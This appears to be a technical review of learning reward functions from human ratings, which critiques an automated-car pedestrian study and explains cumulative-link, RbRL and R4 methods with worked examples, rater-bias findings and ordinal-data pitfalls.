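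Fox and Ludvig conclude that participants fell into two groups, one that expects automated cars to drive better than people and one that expects the opposite. This is plausible, but their plot pools answers from many participants, and no participant met more than five human-driven cars. The same person could have guessed "automated" after one good drive and "human" after the next, and enough people doing this would also produce two clusters. To show that the groups exist, they would need to check whether individual participants leaned the same way each time.

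The split matters because beliefs about the driver might affect how safe people feel. *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) describes a prediction that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around autonomous vehicles than around human-driven ones, and will therefore take more risks. If that is true of only some people, two participants could give the same drive different safety ratings because they made different guesses about who was driving. People could also have first decided that a drive was good, then used that judgement to guess who was driving. Fox and Ludvig collected both answers after the same encounter, so they can't tell which influenced the other.

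### What the ratings responded to

Participants need to judge speed, position and steering separately, because each rating changes a different part of the reward. The speed ratings suggest they didn't fully do so. Most were near the middle of the scale, but the very low ones typically went to cars that failed to head for their destination, and the very high ones to cars that barely strayed from the path. A participant who rated the speed −3 may have been complaining about the route, but the program would still have changed the speed exponent.

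Steering ratings were lower in general, and lowest for cars that often made large changes of direction. Position ratings fell when a car left an efficient path, especially if it did so early. Erratic movement was common in the drives that people rated as unsafe, and Fox and Ludvig conclude that the main way to improve the cars is to make them more predictable. A better-trained policy would probably wander less regardless of its exponents, so more training might have improved the ratings more than any choice among the 125 policies.

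Direction of travel also affected the driving. Under the adjusted rewards, cars going from right to left typically covered about three-quarters of the route before their actions began to look random. The fixed-reward car drove better from right to left. The program was supposed to pick a direction at random, but 75% of trips went from left to right, and Fox and Ludvig could not explain why.

One possible cause is the way the program generated random numbers. Computers calculate them from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Fox and Ludvig used only three seeds. If the program returned to its seed every time the simulator started, it would have made only a few independent choices of direction, and a 75% share would not be surprising. Many participants would then also have seen cars going the same way in the same encounter. If more cars came from the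 right in the first encounter than in the tenth, the ratings could have risen for that reason alone.

The researchers learned little from how participants moved. Fox had planned an interactive simulator partly to find out whether pedestrians would exploit a cautious car. If a car always stops when it perceives a certain level of risk, a pedestrian can get priority every time by stepping out and raising that risk. Fox and Ludvig detected no such behaviour, and they found no sign that people who rated a car as safe moved more confidently around it. Many participants stopped or lingered, perhaps to watch the car. They could not get hurt and, as far as Fox and Ludvig's account shows, had no reason to hurry. The ratings therefore measure how safe the driving looked to someone at a keyboard, which may differ from how safe a pedestrian would feel in the road.

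### Why the ratings rose and then levelled off

According to Fox and Ludvig, the ratings rose because the feedback led the program to better policies. The timing is consistent with this, since the ratings improved as soon as the first feedback took effect. But the first encounter was also the participant's first experience of the keyboard, the road and the car, so a second encounter might have felt safer even with the same car. The policies that replaced the plain one may also have been trained for longer, in which case almost any replacement, even one chosen at random, could have been an improvement.

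The resets help to separate these explanations. At the eleventh encounter, the plain car returned, but the participant now had ten encounters' experience. The ratings rose again during the second block, which first-time unfamiliarity can hardly explain. However, any further-trained policy might have done better than the plain one, regardless of the ratings.

Because the fixed-reward car stayed the same throughout, its ratings provide another check on whether people's standards changed. These ratings did not change noticeably from block to block, so people probably did not become much more generous or much stricter after the seventh encounter. Their standards could still have changed during the first six, when much of the improvement took place.

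Fox and Ludvig offer several explanations for the levelling off. The cars may have become as good as the available policies allowed, participants may have lowered their expectations as they got used to the system, or the ratings may have been settling into an equilibrium. They also suggest the system may have found a good policy and then moved away from it. This could easily happen because a good rating changes the parameters just as a bad one does.

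A limit on the available policies would explain why later blocks did not end higher than the first, but not why the improvement within a block disappeared. Each block started again with the same plain car and the same 125 policies, so if feedback reliably led to better policies, the ratings should have risen by a similar amount every time. The idea that the system moved away from good policies would not explain the disappearance either, because that could have happened in any block.

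The fixed-reward car's ratings stayed level, which suggests that lower expectations don't explain the disappearance. If people had become used to poor driving, they would have rated the plain car higher at the start of the later blocks, leaving less room for improvement, but they should also have rated the fixed-reward car higher. Boredom is another possibility, since someone who has already answered 150 questions may stop paying attention, and careless ratings would select policies more or less at random.

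The improvement may have continued in the later blocks. If the ratings really rose by 0.2 points in every block, and varied as much as they did in the first ten encounters, a Z test would detect the rise a little under half the time, so two significant results out of five would be normal. To show that the later blocks were different, Fox and Ludvig would have to compare the size of the improvement between blocks rather than test each block separately.

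### What a control group would look like

The most direct control would pair each participant with a partner. The program would use the first person's ratings to choose the cars, as before, and the partner would meet the same cars in the same order. The program would ignore the partner's ratings. Both would have the same experience of the simulator and see equally well-trained policies, so any difference in their later ratings would come from whether the program had adapted the cars to the person rating them. If the two groups' ratings rose equally, adapting to the individual would have added nothing, although the policies might still have been better than the plain one.

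A further group could meet the plain car in all 50 encounters, which would show how much ratings change through familiarity alone. Researchers at Warwick had already used a similar arrangement with real vehicles, in an experiment described by the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International in 2019. The researchers took 43 volunteers into a warehouse laid out like a pedestrianised town centre. Half took four rides in a car that drove with full machine efficiency, and the others took four in a car that imitated average human driving. Neither style proved ideal, and the results suggested that a blend might work best. Because each group's driving style stayed the same, a change in confidence between the first and fourth rides would be hard to attribute to better driving.

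It would also help to know whether people can tell the 125 policies apart. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* describes a virtual-reality study in which the experimenters set the driving style themselves. The aggressive cars reacted to pedestrians much later than the normal or defensive ones. Fox and Ludvig could similarly assign policies to participants at random and compare the average ratings. If the policies all received similar ratings, feedback could not have led anyone to a much better car. Fox and Ludvig had hoped to identify the exponents that people liked best, but they didn't report any in their published results.

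Fox and Ludvig propose comparing their participants with a group who do not interact with the car. This comparison would test whether controlling the pedestrian changes people's judgements, but not whether the car's adaptation improves those judgements.

Some of these questions may not need a new experiment. Fox and Ludvig have published their anonymised data on the Open Science Framework, a public research repository, so anyone could compare how people rated the plain car in encounters 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41. If the ratings jumped between encounters 1 and 11 and then stayed the same, that would suggest that much of the initial rise came from getting used to the simulator. If they fell back to about −1.33 at every reset, familiarity would be a poor explanation, and the replacement policies would probably have been better than the plain one.

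## Fitting a reward model to many ratings

Fox and Ludvig's program uses three ratings to choose the next car and then discards them. Fitting a reward model uses all the ratings together. The model predicts a reward for every step of a segment, and these predictions add up to the segment's return. A training program adjusts the model until the returns fit the ratings. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ mainly in what they assume about the gaps between points on the rating scale.

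### From a rating to a reward at every step

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu et al., 2024) uses a neural network to predict the reward for a given state and action. The rater judges only whole segments, but these ratings can still determine the rewards of single steps, as a small example shows.

Suppose the reward model has two adjustable numbers: *a*, the reward for a step in which the car drives straight, and *b*, the reward for a step in which it swerves. A rater watches three segments of ten steps each.

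| Straight steps | Swerving steps | Rating | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +3 | 10a |
| 8 | 2 | +1 | 8a + 2b |
| 5 | 5 | −2 | 5a + 5b |

Setting *a* to 0.3 and *b* to −0.7 gives returns of exactly 3, 1 and −2. The rater never mentioned swerving, but it is the only thing that differs between the segments, so the model can fit the ratings only by penalising it. If the car had braked hard every time it swerved, the ratings could not show which of the two the rater disliked, and the model could split the penalty between them in any proportion. A real network has far more than two adjustable numbers, so it needs many ratings of varied behaviour.

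The rater can finish rating before the agent starts learning (the *offline* setting) or keep rating new segments while the agent learns (the *online* setting).

### Treating the rating as a number

The simplest method is regression, which minimises the squared difference between each rating and the predicted return. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites two such methods from 2016: El Asri's score-based inverse reinforcement learning and a similar one by Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr. The example above is a regression that happens to fit perfectly.

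Regression assumes all the gaps on the scale are equal, so going from −3 to −2 takes the same increase in return as going from +2 to +3. It also handles the ends of the scale poorly. For example, a drive far better than any the rater has seen can still only get +3, so regression penalises a predicted return of 5 for that drive as heavily as a predicted return of 1.

Even the choice of numbers for the scale can matter. Numbering the seven points 1 to 7 instead of −3 to 3 adds 4 to every rating, so the three segments are now rated 7, 5 and 2, and the fit gives *a* = 0.7 and *b* = −0.3. A straight step is still worth 1 more than a swerving one, but a car that swerves half the time now gains 0.2 per step on average instead of losing 0.2. If leaving the road ends the episode early, this car earns more reward by leaving under the old numbering and by staying under the new one. Fox and Ludvig's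 early cars drove off the screen because of the same incentive to leave.

### Fitting the gaps from the data

Statisticians have a standard way to avoid assuming equal gaps. Peter McCullagh popularised it in 1980 as the *proportional odds model*, as *Ordinal Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Recommendation* (2020) notes, and it belongs to a family called cumulative-link models. The rater's impression of a segment is its return plus a random error. A series of cut-points, c₁, c₂ and so on, divides the range of possible impressions into intervals, one for each point on the scale, and the rater reports the interval that the impression falls into. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, then

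P(rating at most k) = σ(c_k − R), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons uses the same curve. There the rater weighs one return against another, and here against a cut-point.

On a three-point scale of "unsafe", "neutral" and "safe", with cut-points at −1 and 1, a segment with a return of 0.5 has a probability of σ(−1.5), or 0.18, of being rated "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" or "neutral" is σ(0.5), or 0.62, which leaves 0.44 for "neutral" and 0.38 for "safe". The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the rating the rater gave, so it is 1.70 for "unsafe", 0.82 for "neutral" and 0.97 for "safe". Training lowers the total loss by adjusting the reward model and the cut-points.

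The ratings therefore determine the gaps between the cut-points. If a rater answers "neutral" to a wide range of drives, the two cut-points on either side of "neutral" move apart. The top of the scale is no longer a problem either, because raising the return of a segment rated "safe" always lowers its loss. *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019) uses a neural network's output in place of R, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies the model to reward modelling.

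The model assumes that the return has the same effect at every cut-point, as Agresti (1999) explains. Raising the return by 1 multiplies the odds of a rating above any cut-point by about 2.7. In the example, raising the return from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the odds of "safe" from 0.61 to 1.65 and the odds of "neutral" or better from 4.5 to 12.2. The assumption could fail for a pedestrian who calls every near miss "very unsafe" but chooses between "safe" and "very safe" on different grounds, such as whether the car slowed down early.

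Cut-points show where a drive falls on the rating scale, as well as which drive was better, which is all that comparisons show. But cut-points do not fix the zero point of the reward, because adding 4 to every return and every cut-point leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The incentive to leave the road early is therefore still undetermined. A designer could determine this incentive by setting the cut-point between unsafe and safe drives to 0.

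Researchers can also use the same model to analyse experiments. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) uses it to re-examine a survey on learning conditions that the original researchers had tested with analysis of variance, which assumes equal gaps between adjacent ratings. The model would also suit Fox and Ludvig's data better than their Z test, which makes the same assumption.

### Class boundaries in RbRL

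White and colleagues designed their own model of the rater for RbRL. Their program first normalises the predicted returns to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest return among the rated segments and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest.

Next it places the class boundaries so that each class contains as many segments as the rater assigned to it. Suppose a rater calls five segments bad, three okay and two good, and the normalised returns are 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The boundary between "bad" and "okay" is halfway between the fifth and sixth returns, at 0.35, and the boundary between "okay" and "good" is halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.8. The five lowest returns need not belong to the five segments the rater called bad, because at this stage only the counts have to match. White and colleagues chose this method because people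 may use the points on a scale in very different proportions.

RbRL therefore doesn't assume equal gaps between ratings, but its boundaries depend on which segments the rater saw. In a cumulative-link model, training fits the cut-points together with the reward model, whereas RbRL recomputes its boundaries from the current returns and the rating counts.

The probability of class i depends on its lower boundary Bᵢ and its upper boundary Bᵢ₊₁:

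P(class i) is proportional to exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

The product in the exponent is negative when the return R lies between the two boundaries and positive when it lies outside them, so the class that contains the return is always the most probable. The designer sets the constant k, which controls how consistent the rater is assumed to be.

Suppose five classes have boundaries at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and k is 30. For a return of 0.5, the middle class has a product of 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01 and a weight of exp(0.3) = 1.35. Each neighbouring class has a product of 0.03 and a weight of 0.41, and each end class has a product of 0.15 and a weight of 0.011. Dividing each weight by the total of 2.19 gives probabilities of about 0.62 for the middle class, 0.19 for each neighbour and 0.005 for each end class.

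The cross-entropy loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the actual rating. It is 0.48 if the rater chose the middle class, 1.68 for a class next to it and 5.28 for a class at either end. Training changes the reward model to lower the sum of these losses over all rated segments.

Within the middle class, the loss is lowest at the midpoint, where the class's probability is 0.62. At a return of 0.42 the probability is 0.51, so training pushes that return towards 0.5, even though 0.42 is already in the right class. The lowest class is most probable at a return of 0 and the highest at 1, since those returns are furthest from the competing classes. White and colleagues' statement that every class is most probable at its midpoint is therefore not true of these two classes.

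### Extensions of RbRL from 2025

The constant k strongly affects how RbRL behaves. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried values from 0.1 to 10 with simulated raters and recommend a value near 1. A k this low removes most of the pull towards midpoints, although it also makes the five probabilities in the example nearly equal (0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18), as if the rater were almost guessing. With five equal classes and k at 1, the two lowest ratings push returns towards 0 and the two highest push them towards 1, with the extreme ratings pushing about twice as hard as the ones next to them. The model then works mainly by separating good segments from bad ones.

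The evidence for k = 1 is weak. It gave the best average in four of six settings, but in one of them, a four-legged robot with six rating classes, the scores were 478 for k = 1 and 474 for k = 5, each with a margin of about 138. Scores also varied more between experiments than they did with most of the tuning. A simulated walking robot with two rating classes scored 923 in the test of k, but 564 with dropout at zero in the test of *dropout*, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Rose and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress. Their largest gain came from changing the network's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, which raised a running robot's score from 130 to almost 300.

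They also tried a new probability formula that uses the squared distance from each class's midpoint. It is the same as the original formula when the classes are equally wide, but it can put a return in the wrong class when they are not. If the lowest class runs from 0 to 0.6 and the next from 0.6 to 0.8, their midpoints are 0.3 and 0.7, so a return of 0.55 is closer to the second midpoint although it lies in the first class.

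In a different extension, *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) bring back regression. They object that RbRL's loss ignores the order of the classes, so that a rating of 3 is no closer to 4 than to 1. Cross-entropy in general does ignore order, but RbRL's loss does not, because its probabilities all depend on where a single return lies among ordered boundaries. In the example, the loss was 5.28 for missing by two classes and 1.68 for missing by one.

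Wu and colleagues' model adds a regression loss to RbRL's loss. The regression target is the logarithm of 1 plus half the sum of the ratings over the segment's steps. If a segment has 50 steps and each step carries the segment's rating, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become targets of 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The gap between the targets for 0 and 1 is then almost five times as large as the gap between the targets for 1 and 2. Wu and colleagues justify the logarithm mainly by numerical stability and offer no evidence that raters see the scale this way.

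Wu and colleagues adjust the weight of each loss during training. Each loss L enters the total as L/(2λ²) + log λ, where λ is adjustable. This term is smallest when λ² equals L. At that point the total is half the sum of the logarithms of the two losses, plus a constant, so halving either loss reduces the total by the same amount. Wu and colleagues present the weights as a way to imitate how people switch between sorting behaviour into categories and judging how good it is, but the weights only reflect how well each part currently fits.

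They tested the combination on six simulated control tasks with 2,000 synthetic ratings and two to six rating classes, running each version ten times. It consistently outperformed RbRL. With a suitable number of classes, it also outperformed an agent trained on the true reward in every task, although this compares the best of five versions with a single alternative. Dropping either loss usually made the results worse.

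In *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) use the ratings a second time, to steer the policy directly. While the agent learns from RbRL's reward, an extra term is meant to push its behaviour away from segments with low ratings. The lowest class has a weight of 1, the next 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. These weights are another assumption about the gaps between ratings. As printed, the formula has the wrong sign and would pull the policy towards the bad segments, so the actual code presumably differs. The method scored higher than RbRL in 22 of 24 settings. Its most impressive gain, 226% on the four-legged robot, is doubtful because the score behind it matches one for the walking robot to the last decimal place.

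### Using only the order

Another approach is to discard most of the information in the gaps between scores. Liu and colleagues turn scores from 0 to 10 into pairwise comparisons, so 100 scored trajectories yield 4,950 pairs, and fit them with the Bradley-Terry formula. They keep a little information about the gaps by making the target less certain when two scores are close. With their settings, a one-point difference gives a target probability of 0.94 that the higher-scoring trajectory is better, and a five-point difference gives 0.99.

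Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) rank several trajectories at once in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. At each training step, their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), draws one trajectory at random from each rating class, so the ratings give their correct order. It then predicts the trajectories' returns and ranks them from 0 upwards. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the ratings.

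Suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The middle and lowest trajectories are swapped, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. If the order is right, the loss is 0, whether the returns from lowest to highest are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300.

Ordinary ranks would make training difficult, because a small change in a return usually leaves them unchanged and so gives no indication of which way to adjust the model. R4 therefore uses a *differentiable sort*, which produces approximate ranks that change smoothly with the returns. In an example by Kharyal and colleagues, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have true ranks of 1, 0 and 2 and smooth ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. The program makes 64 draws for each update and averages the loss over them.

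R4 has no class boundaries to set, and raters can add or merge classes as they go. But while the order is wrong, the loss still depends on the size of the gaps between ratings, because it treats the ratings as equally spaced numbers. For example, swapping the top and bottom of three trajectories gives a loss of 8/3, four times as much as swapping two neighbours.

### What R4's theorem guarantees

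Kharyal and colleagues call a reward function feasible if it gives every trajectory a higher return than any trajectory with a lower rating. They prove that the reward functions with the lowest possible R4 loss are exactly the feasible ones. The set of lowest-loss reward functions is therefore *complete*, meaning it leaves out no feasible reward function, and *minimal*, meaning it contains no others. If a reward function is feasible, every rank equals its rating and the loss is 0. Conversely, if the loss is 0 for every possible draw, every rank equals its rating, so the reward function is feasible.

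The theorem needs three assumptions. The rater must have a fixed reward function in mind and sort trajectories by their returns without error. The reward model must be able to represent that function. The differentiable sort must produce the true ranks or come close. With three classes, the permitted error is just under 0.45. The smooth ranks in the example above are off by more than that, but Kharyal and colleagues show that the sort usually gives exact ranks with suitable settings.

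Under the same assumptions, the true reward function can fail to minimise RbRL's loss. Suppose two drives in a class that runs from 0.4 to 0.6 have true returns of 0.42 and 0.58. The loss is lower if the reward model gives both a return of 0.5. Kharyal and colleagues prove the general result with a class whose true returns all lie slightly above the midpoint.

This comparison favours R4 because it tests a model of an inconsistent rater on ratings from a perfect one. A cumulative-link model has the same pull, since "neutral" is most probable at a return of 0 when the cut-points are −1 and 1. The pull does harm when each segment has only one rating. If many people rated the drive with a return of 0.5, and 18% of them said "unsafe", 44% "neutral" and 38% "safe", the best-fitting return would be 0.5 again, so ratings with errors can help locate a return within its class.

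Kharyal and colleagues show that, with such errors, R4's loss fits the average rating of each trajectory, and that R4 recovers the right order as long as better trajectories have higher average ratings. But if the gaps between scale points are unequal, the order of the averages can depend on the numbers assigned to the points, so unequal gaps are again a problem for R4.

The guarantee is also about the order of the rated trajectories, not the rewards of single steps. In the example with straight and swerving steps, the three returns are in the right order whenever *a* is greater than *b*. The feasible set therefore includes *a* = 0.3 and *b* = −0.7, but also *a* = −1 and *b* = −2, which would give every step a negative reward and encourage the car to leave the road. The ratings are not enough to exclude the second pair. R4 adds a small penalty on large rewards, which favours values near 0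 for reasons unrelated to the ratings.

### R4 against RbRL

Kharyal and colleagues compared the two losses on simulated robots. In the offline tests, they trained an agent on the true reward, stored its trajectories and rated them automatically by their true returns, with equal numbers in each class. They then fitted reward models with R4 and RbRL, trained new agents on them, and scored those agents by the true reward. They ran each method five times. The table shows average final scores, where higher is better, together with p-values for the final score and for the area under the learning curve, which also reflects how fast the agent learned. The last two rows come from the study with human raters.

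| Task | Ratings | R4 | RbRL | p, final score | p, learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (an arm reaching a target) | Simulated | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.0398 | 0.0527 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | Simulated | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.3108 | 0.0022 |
| Half Cheetah (running) | Simulated | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.0671 | 0.0151 |
| Reacher | Human | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.0047 | 0.0059 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | Human | 1,410 | 724 | 0.0055 | 0.0012 |

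R4 had the higher average in every simulated test, but on each task the difference was significant at the 0.05 level on only one of the two measures. Kharyal and colleagues report p below 0.03 for all three tasks, but their own figure for Reacher is 0.0398. The Reacher result is weak because they tested two measures per task without correcting for multiple comparisons.

Their test of rating errors supports R4 more clearly. On the pendulum task, where R4 and RbRL ended with similar scores when the ratings were perfect, they moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 performed about as well with errors in 80% of the ratings as RbRL did with errors in 10%. The theorem assumes that raters make no mistakes, which isn't true of real raters, so this result probably matters more.

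Eight people took part in the human study, seven of them on Reacher and six on Hopper. They watched 159 clips for Reacher or 115 for Hopper, and could replay or skip a clip. For each task, Kharyal and colleagues drew 100 of each person's ratings at random and fitted five reward models per person with each method. R4 did better on both tasks and both measures, with p below 0.006 in every comparison. The standard deviations and test statistics for Hopper are consistent with six people, but those for Reacher imply only five, so the Reacher test may have left out two participants.

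The participants chose their own number of rating classes, from 4 to 12, and could extend the scale downwards if they saw a clip worse than any before. Some classes held just one clip. R4 draws from every class each time, so that clip has as much influence as a whole class of thirty, and one careless rating could badly distort the learned reward. Agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones, which suggests that such distortion was uncommon.

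Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Kharyal and colleagues introduced the questionnaire partway through the study, so the first three participants did not fill it in. The figure doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing, because the study tested no other form of feedback. It also doesn't show that rating is easy for the general public, because seven of the eight participants had a background in computing. The researchers had also told participants what good behaviour looked like. For Hopper, several hops in a row were better than one hop, and one hop was better than standing briefly and falling over. These instructions make it possible to score the agents by the true reward, but they also mean that participants were partly applying the researchers' standard, unlike a pedestrian who rates how safe a car feels without any instructions.

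The comparisons used White and colleagues' original method, not the 2025 versions. The choice of k affects how strongly RbRL pulls returns towards midpoints, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

### Reward models and Fox and Ludvig's exponents

A reward model can learn preferences that nobody anticipated. No setting of Fox and Ludvig's exponents can make the car keep away from the pedestrian, but a network that takes in the positions of both could learn to penalise coming too close if people gave low ratings to drives that did. It could also learn whether people dislike fast cars or slow ones, whereas Fox and Ludvig's rule treats every low rating for speed the same way. It could even learn that people prefer a moderate speed, which no positive exponent can express.

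This flexibility requires more data. Fox and Ludvig's program can respond after a single encounter because a designer has already chosen the terms and the training is complete. R4's human study used 100 ratings per person for each task, and the simulated tests of RbRL used 1,000 or 2,000. Refitting a reward model also means retraining the policy, which takes too long to do while a pedestrian waits.

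The exponents are also easier to understand. Anyone can see that a car has a steering exponent of 2 and work out how much a 45-degree turn reduces its reward. A designer usually has to test a neural network in different situations to find out what it rewards, even if the network is as small as the single layer of ten units that R4 used for Reacher.

A compromise would be to keep a few readable terms and fit their weights to the ratings. A designer could add the distance to the pedestrian and a squared speed term to the existing three terms, then estimate all the weights with a cumulative-link model. The squared term would allow an intermediate speed to receive the highest reward. The ratings would determine the sign and size of each weight, and the reward would still be a short formula.

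Fox and Ludvig's published data could be enough to fit a reward model, since their 124 participants rated 6,200 encounters. But each person rated only 50, so a separate model for each participant would have half the 100 ratings that Kharyal and colleagues used for each of theirs. Pooling everyone's ratings would solve that, but fitting a single set of cut-points would mean assuming that all 124 people meant the same thing by a rating of −1.

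## What a rating measures and how raters differ

A pedestrian who gives a car −1 for safety may mean that the encounter as a whole went slightly badly, that the car could have handled it better, or that it came too close at one point. Most methods for fitting reward models assume the first meaning. White and colleagues assume that a higher return means a higher rating, and simulated raters usually follow the same rule. For example, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) divided the range of segment returns into ten intervals of equal width and rated each segment from 1 to 10 according to its interval. Such raters respond only to the return and treat every step on the scale as equally large, so experiments with them can't show how well a method works with people who respond to other things and whose steps are unequal.

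### Return, regret and the worst moment

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge *regret*, which measures how far a behaviour falls short of the best one available. In a task without chance events, the regret of a segment is

regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end))

Here R is the segment's return, and V* is the return the agent would get from a state by acting optimally. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the car starts four steps from its goal, so V* is −4. Two steps towards the goal have a return of −2 and end where V* is −2, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. Two steps away from the goal also have a return of −2, but they end where V* is −6, so the regret is 4. A rater who judges by return would rate the two segments equally, while one who judges by regret would prefer the first.

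Return and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that ends just before the crash, and another of a car that escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret.

Knox and colleagues developed the regret model for pairwise comparisons and tested it with a simulated delivery van. They taught people what each event was worth in dollars, then collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The regret model predicted these choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for a model based on the return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the choice a person made typically had a predicted probability of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. Regret was the better predictor, but neither model predicted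 individual choices well. The regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

A rating of the situation and a rating of the driving can differ when the situation is bad through no fault of the car. Suppose someone runs into the road and the car stops a metre away. A person rating how safe they felt might give −2, while a person rating the driving might give +2. If a designer treats the +2 as a return and fits a formula with a few fixed terms to it, the formula could reward the car for being close to people.

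A flexible reward model is less vulnerable to this mistake. In a task without chance events or discounting, the negative of a single step's regret is r + V*(next state) − V*(current state). This is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, with V* as the potential, and such bonuses don't change the best policy. If a network learned this quantity, using its output as the reward would therefore still make the right policy optimal. But the network would need enough ratings to learn V* as well as the reward, and all the raters would have to be judging regret.

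Knox and colleagues suspect that training, or how researchers ask for preferences, can influence which quantity people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a course in which people worked out the components of regret for sample segments, then practised choosing between segments and learned whether their choices fitted the model. The course moved their preferences towards regret. Designers of rating scales can at least word the question carefully. "How well did the car drive, given what happened?" is closer to regret than "How safe did you feel?", which is about the experience.

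Raters also have to remember what they are rating. In *Which Moments Matter?* (Bosch, Ihme and Bohmann, 2026), passengers in three German cities rated their public-transport journeys on their phones every five minutes and again at the end. Over 2,576 trips, the lowest and last ratings made during the journey together predicted the end rating best. This combination scored 3,330 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 3,509 for the last rating alone, 3,768 for the mean rating and 5,844 for the trip's duration.

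The result probably overstates the importance of endings, because one of the eight final questions asked specifically about the end of the journey. But the pattern stayed the same when Bosch and colleagues replaced the last rating during the trip with the one before it. They also cite a 2019 study by Abenoza and colleagues in which an average weighted by duration did better than a rule based on the most intense moment and the ending.

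These trips lasted 32 minutes on average, so the finding may not apply to RbRL's clips of one or two seconds, in which the ending is hardly separate from the rest. Fox and Ludvig's encounters were longer, and many of their cars wandered about at the end. If raters give endings more weight, the low ratings may reflect this wandering more than how the car behaved at the crossing.

A return adds up the rewards from every moment, so it can't reproduce a rating rule based only on the worst moment. Suppose a rater takes 2 points off for a drive with one near miss and also 2 points off for a drive with three. If there are equal numbers of each kind of drive, a least-squares fit sets the penalty at 0.8 points per near miss, so the reward model takes off 0.8 for one and 2.4 for three. An agent trained on this reward would accept a near miss to gain anything worth more than 0.8 points, when the rater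 would have wanted at least 2.

A rating can also reflect things unrelated to the agent. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) draws on a 1983 study by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who argued that people use their current mood as information when making an overall judgement. The paper gives the example of a fan whose team has just won and who rates the event highly despite remembering long queues and a confusing exit. Similarly, a participant annoyed with the keyboard could give a car a lower rating.

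### Errors from treating ratings as numbers

Even if a rating follows the return, the steps between points on the scale may be unequal. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles mentioning "Likert" in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data used a *metric* model, which treats the ratings as equally spaced numbers. According to *Ordinal Models*, there were 68 such articles. Liddell and Kruschke show that metric models can find a difference where there is none, miss a real difference, or put two groups in the wrong order.

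A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows that these errors can arise when groups differ in how much their underlying scores vary. For example, a scale might have ratings of −1, 0 and +1, with cut-points at −1 and 1 on the rater's underlying impression. Car A's drives give impressions with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and car B's give impressions with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2. If the impressions are normally distributed, car A gets +1 for 98% of its drives and 0 for the rest, for a mean rating of 0.98. Car B gets +1 for 77% and −1 for 4%, for a mean of 0.73. Car B is better on average but gets the lower mean rating, because its best drives can't be rated above +1 while its poor drives still pull the mean down.

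Liddell and Kruschke also show that averaging several ordinal items does not solve the problem, so two groups' average scores can be in the wrong order even across a whole questionnaire. This is a weakness in the transport study, since Bosch and colleagues average up to eight items and treat the result as almost continuous. Liddell and Kruschke recommend the ordered-probit model, a cumulative-link model with normally distributed errors. They add that no check within a metric analysis reliably detects its mistakes, so a researcher has to fit the ordinal model to find out whether the choice of model mattered.

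### Raters who use different parts of the scale

Some people avoid the ends of a scale, while others mostly use them. Survey researchers call such habits *response styles*. In the transport study, differences between passengers accounted for 20% of the variation in final ratings. Passengers also took different trips, so some of this may reflect better routes rather than more generous raters. Kharyal and colleagues' human study gives more direct evidence, because its participants all rated clips from the same collection. The number of classes they used varied widely, and the same participant often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns.

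Response styles can change the result when a researcher averages ratings. In the table, three raters judge the same three cars. Raters 1 and 2 agree that A is the best and C the worst, but one uses the top of the scale and the other the bottom. Rater 3 has the opposite preference and uses the whole scale.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Rater 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
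| Rater 3 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Mean of the raw ratings | −0.33 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Mean after standardising each rater | +0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

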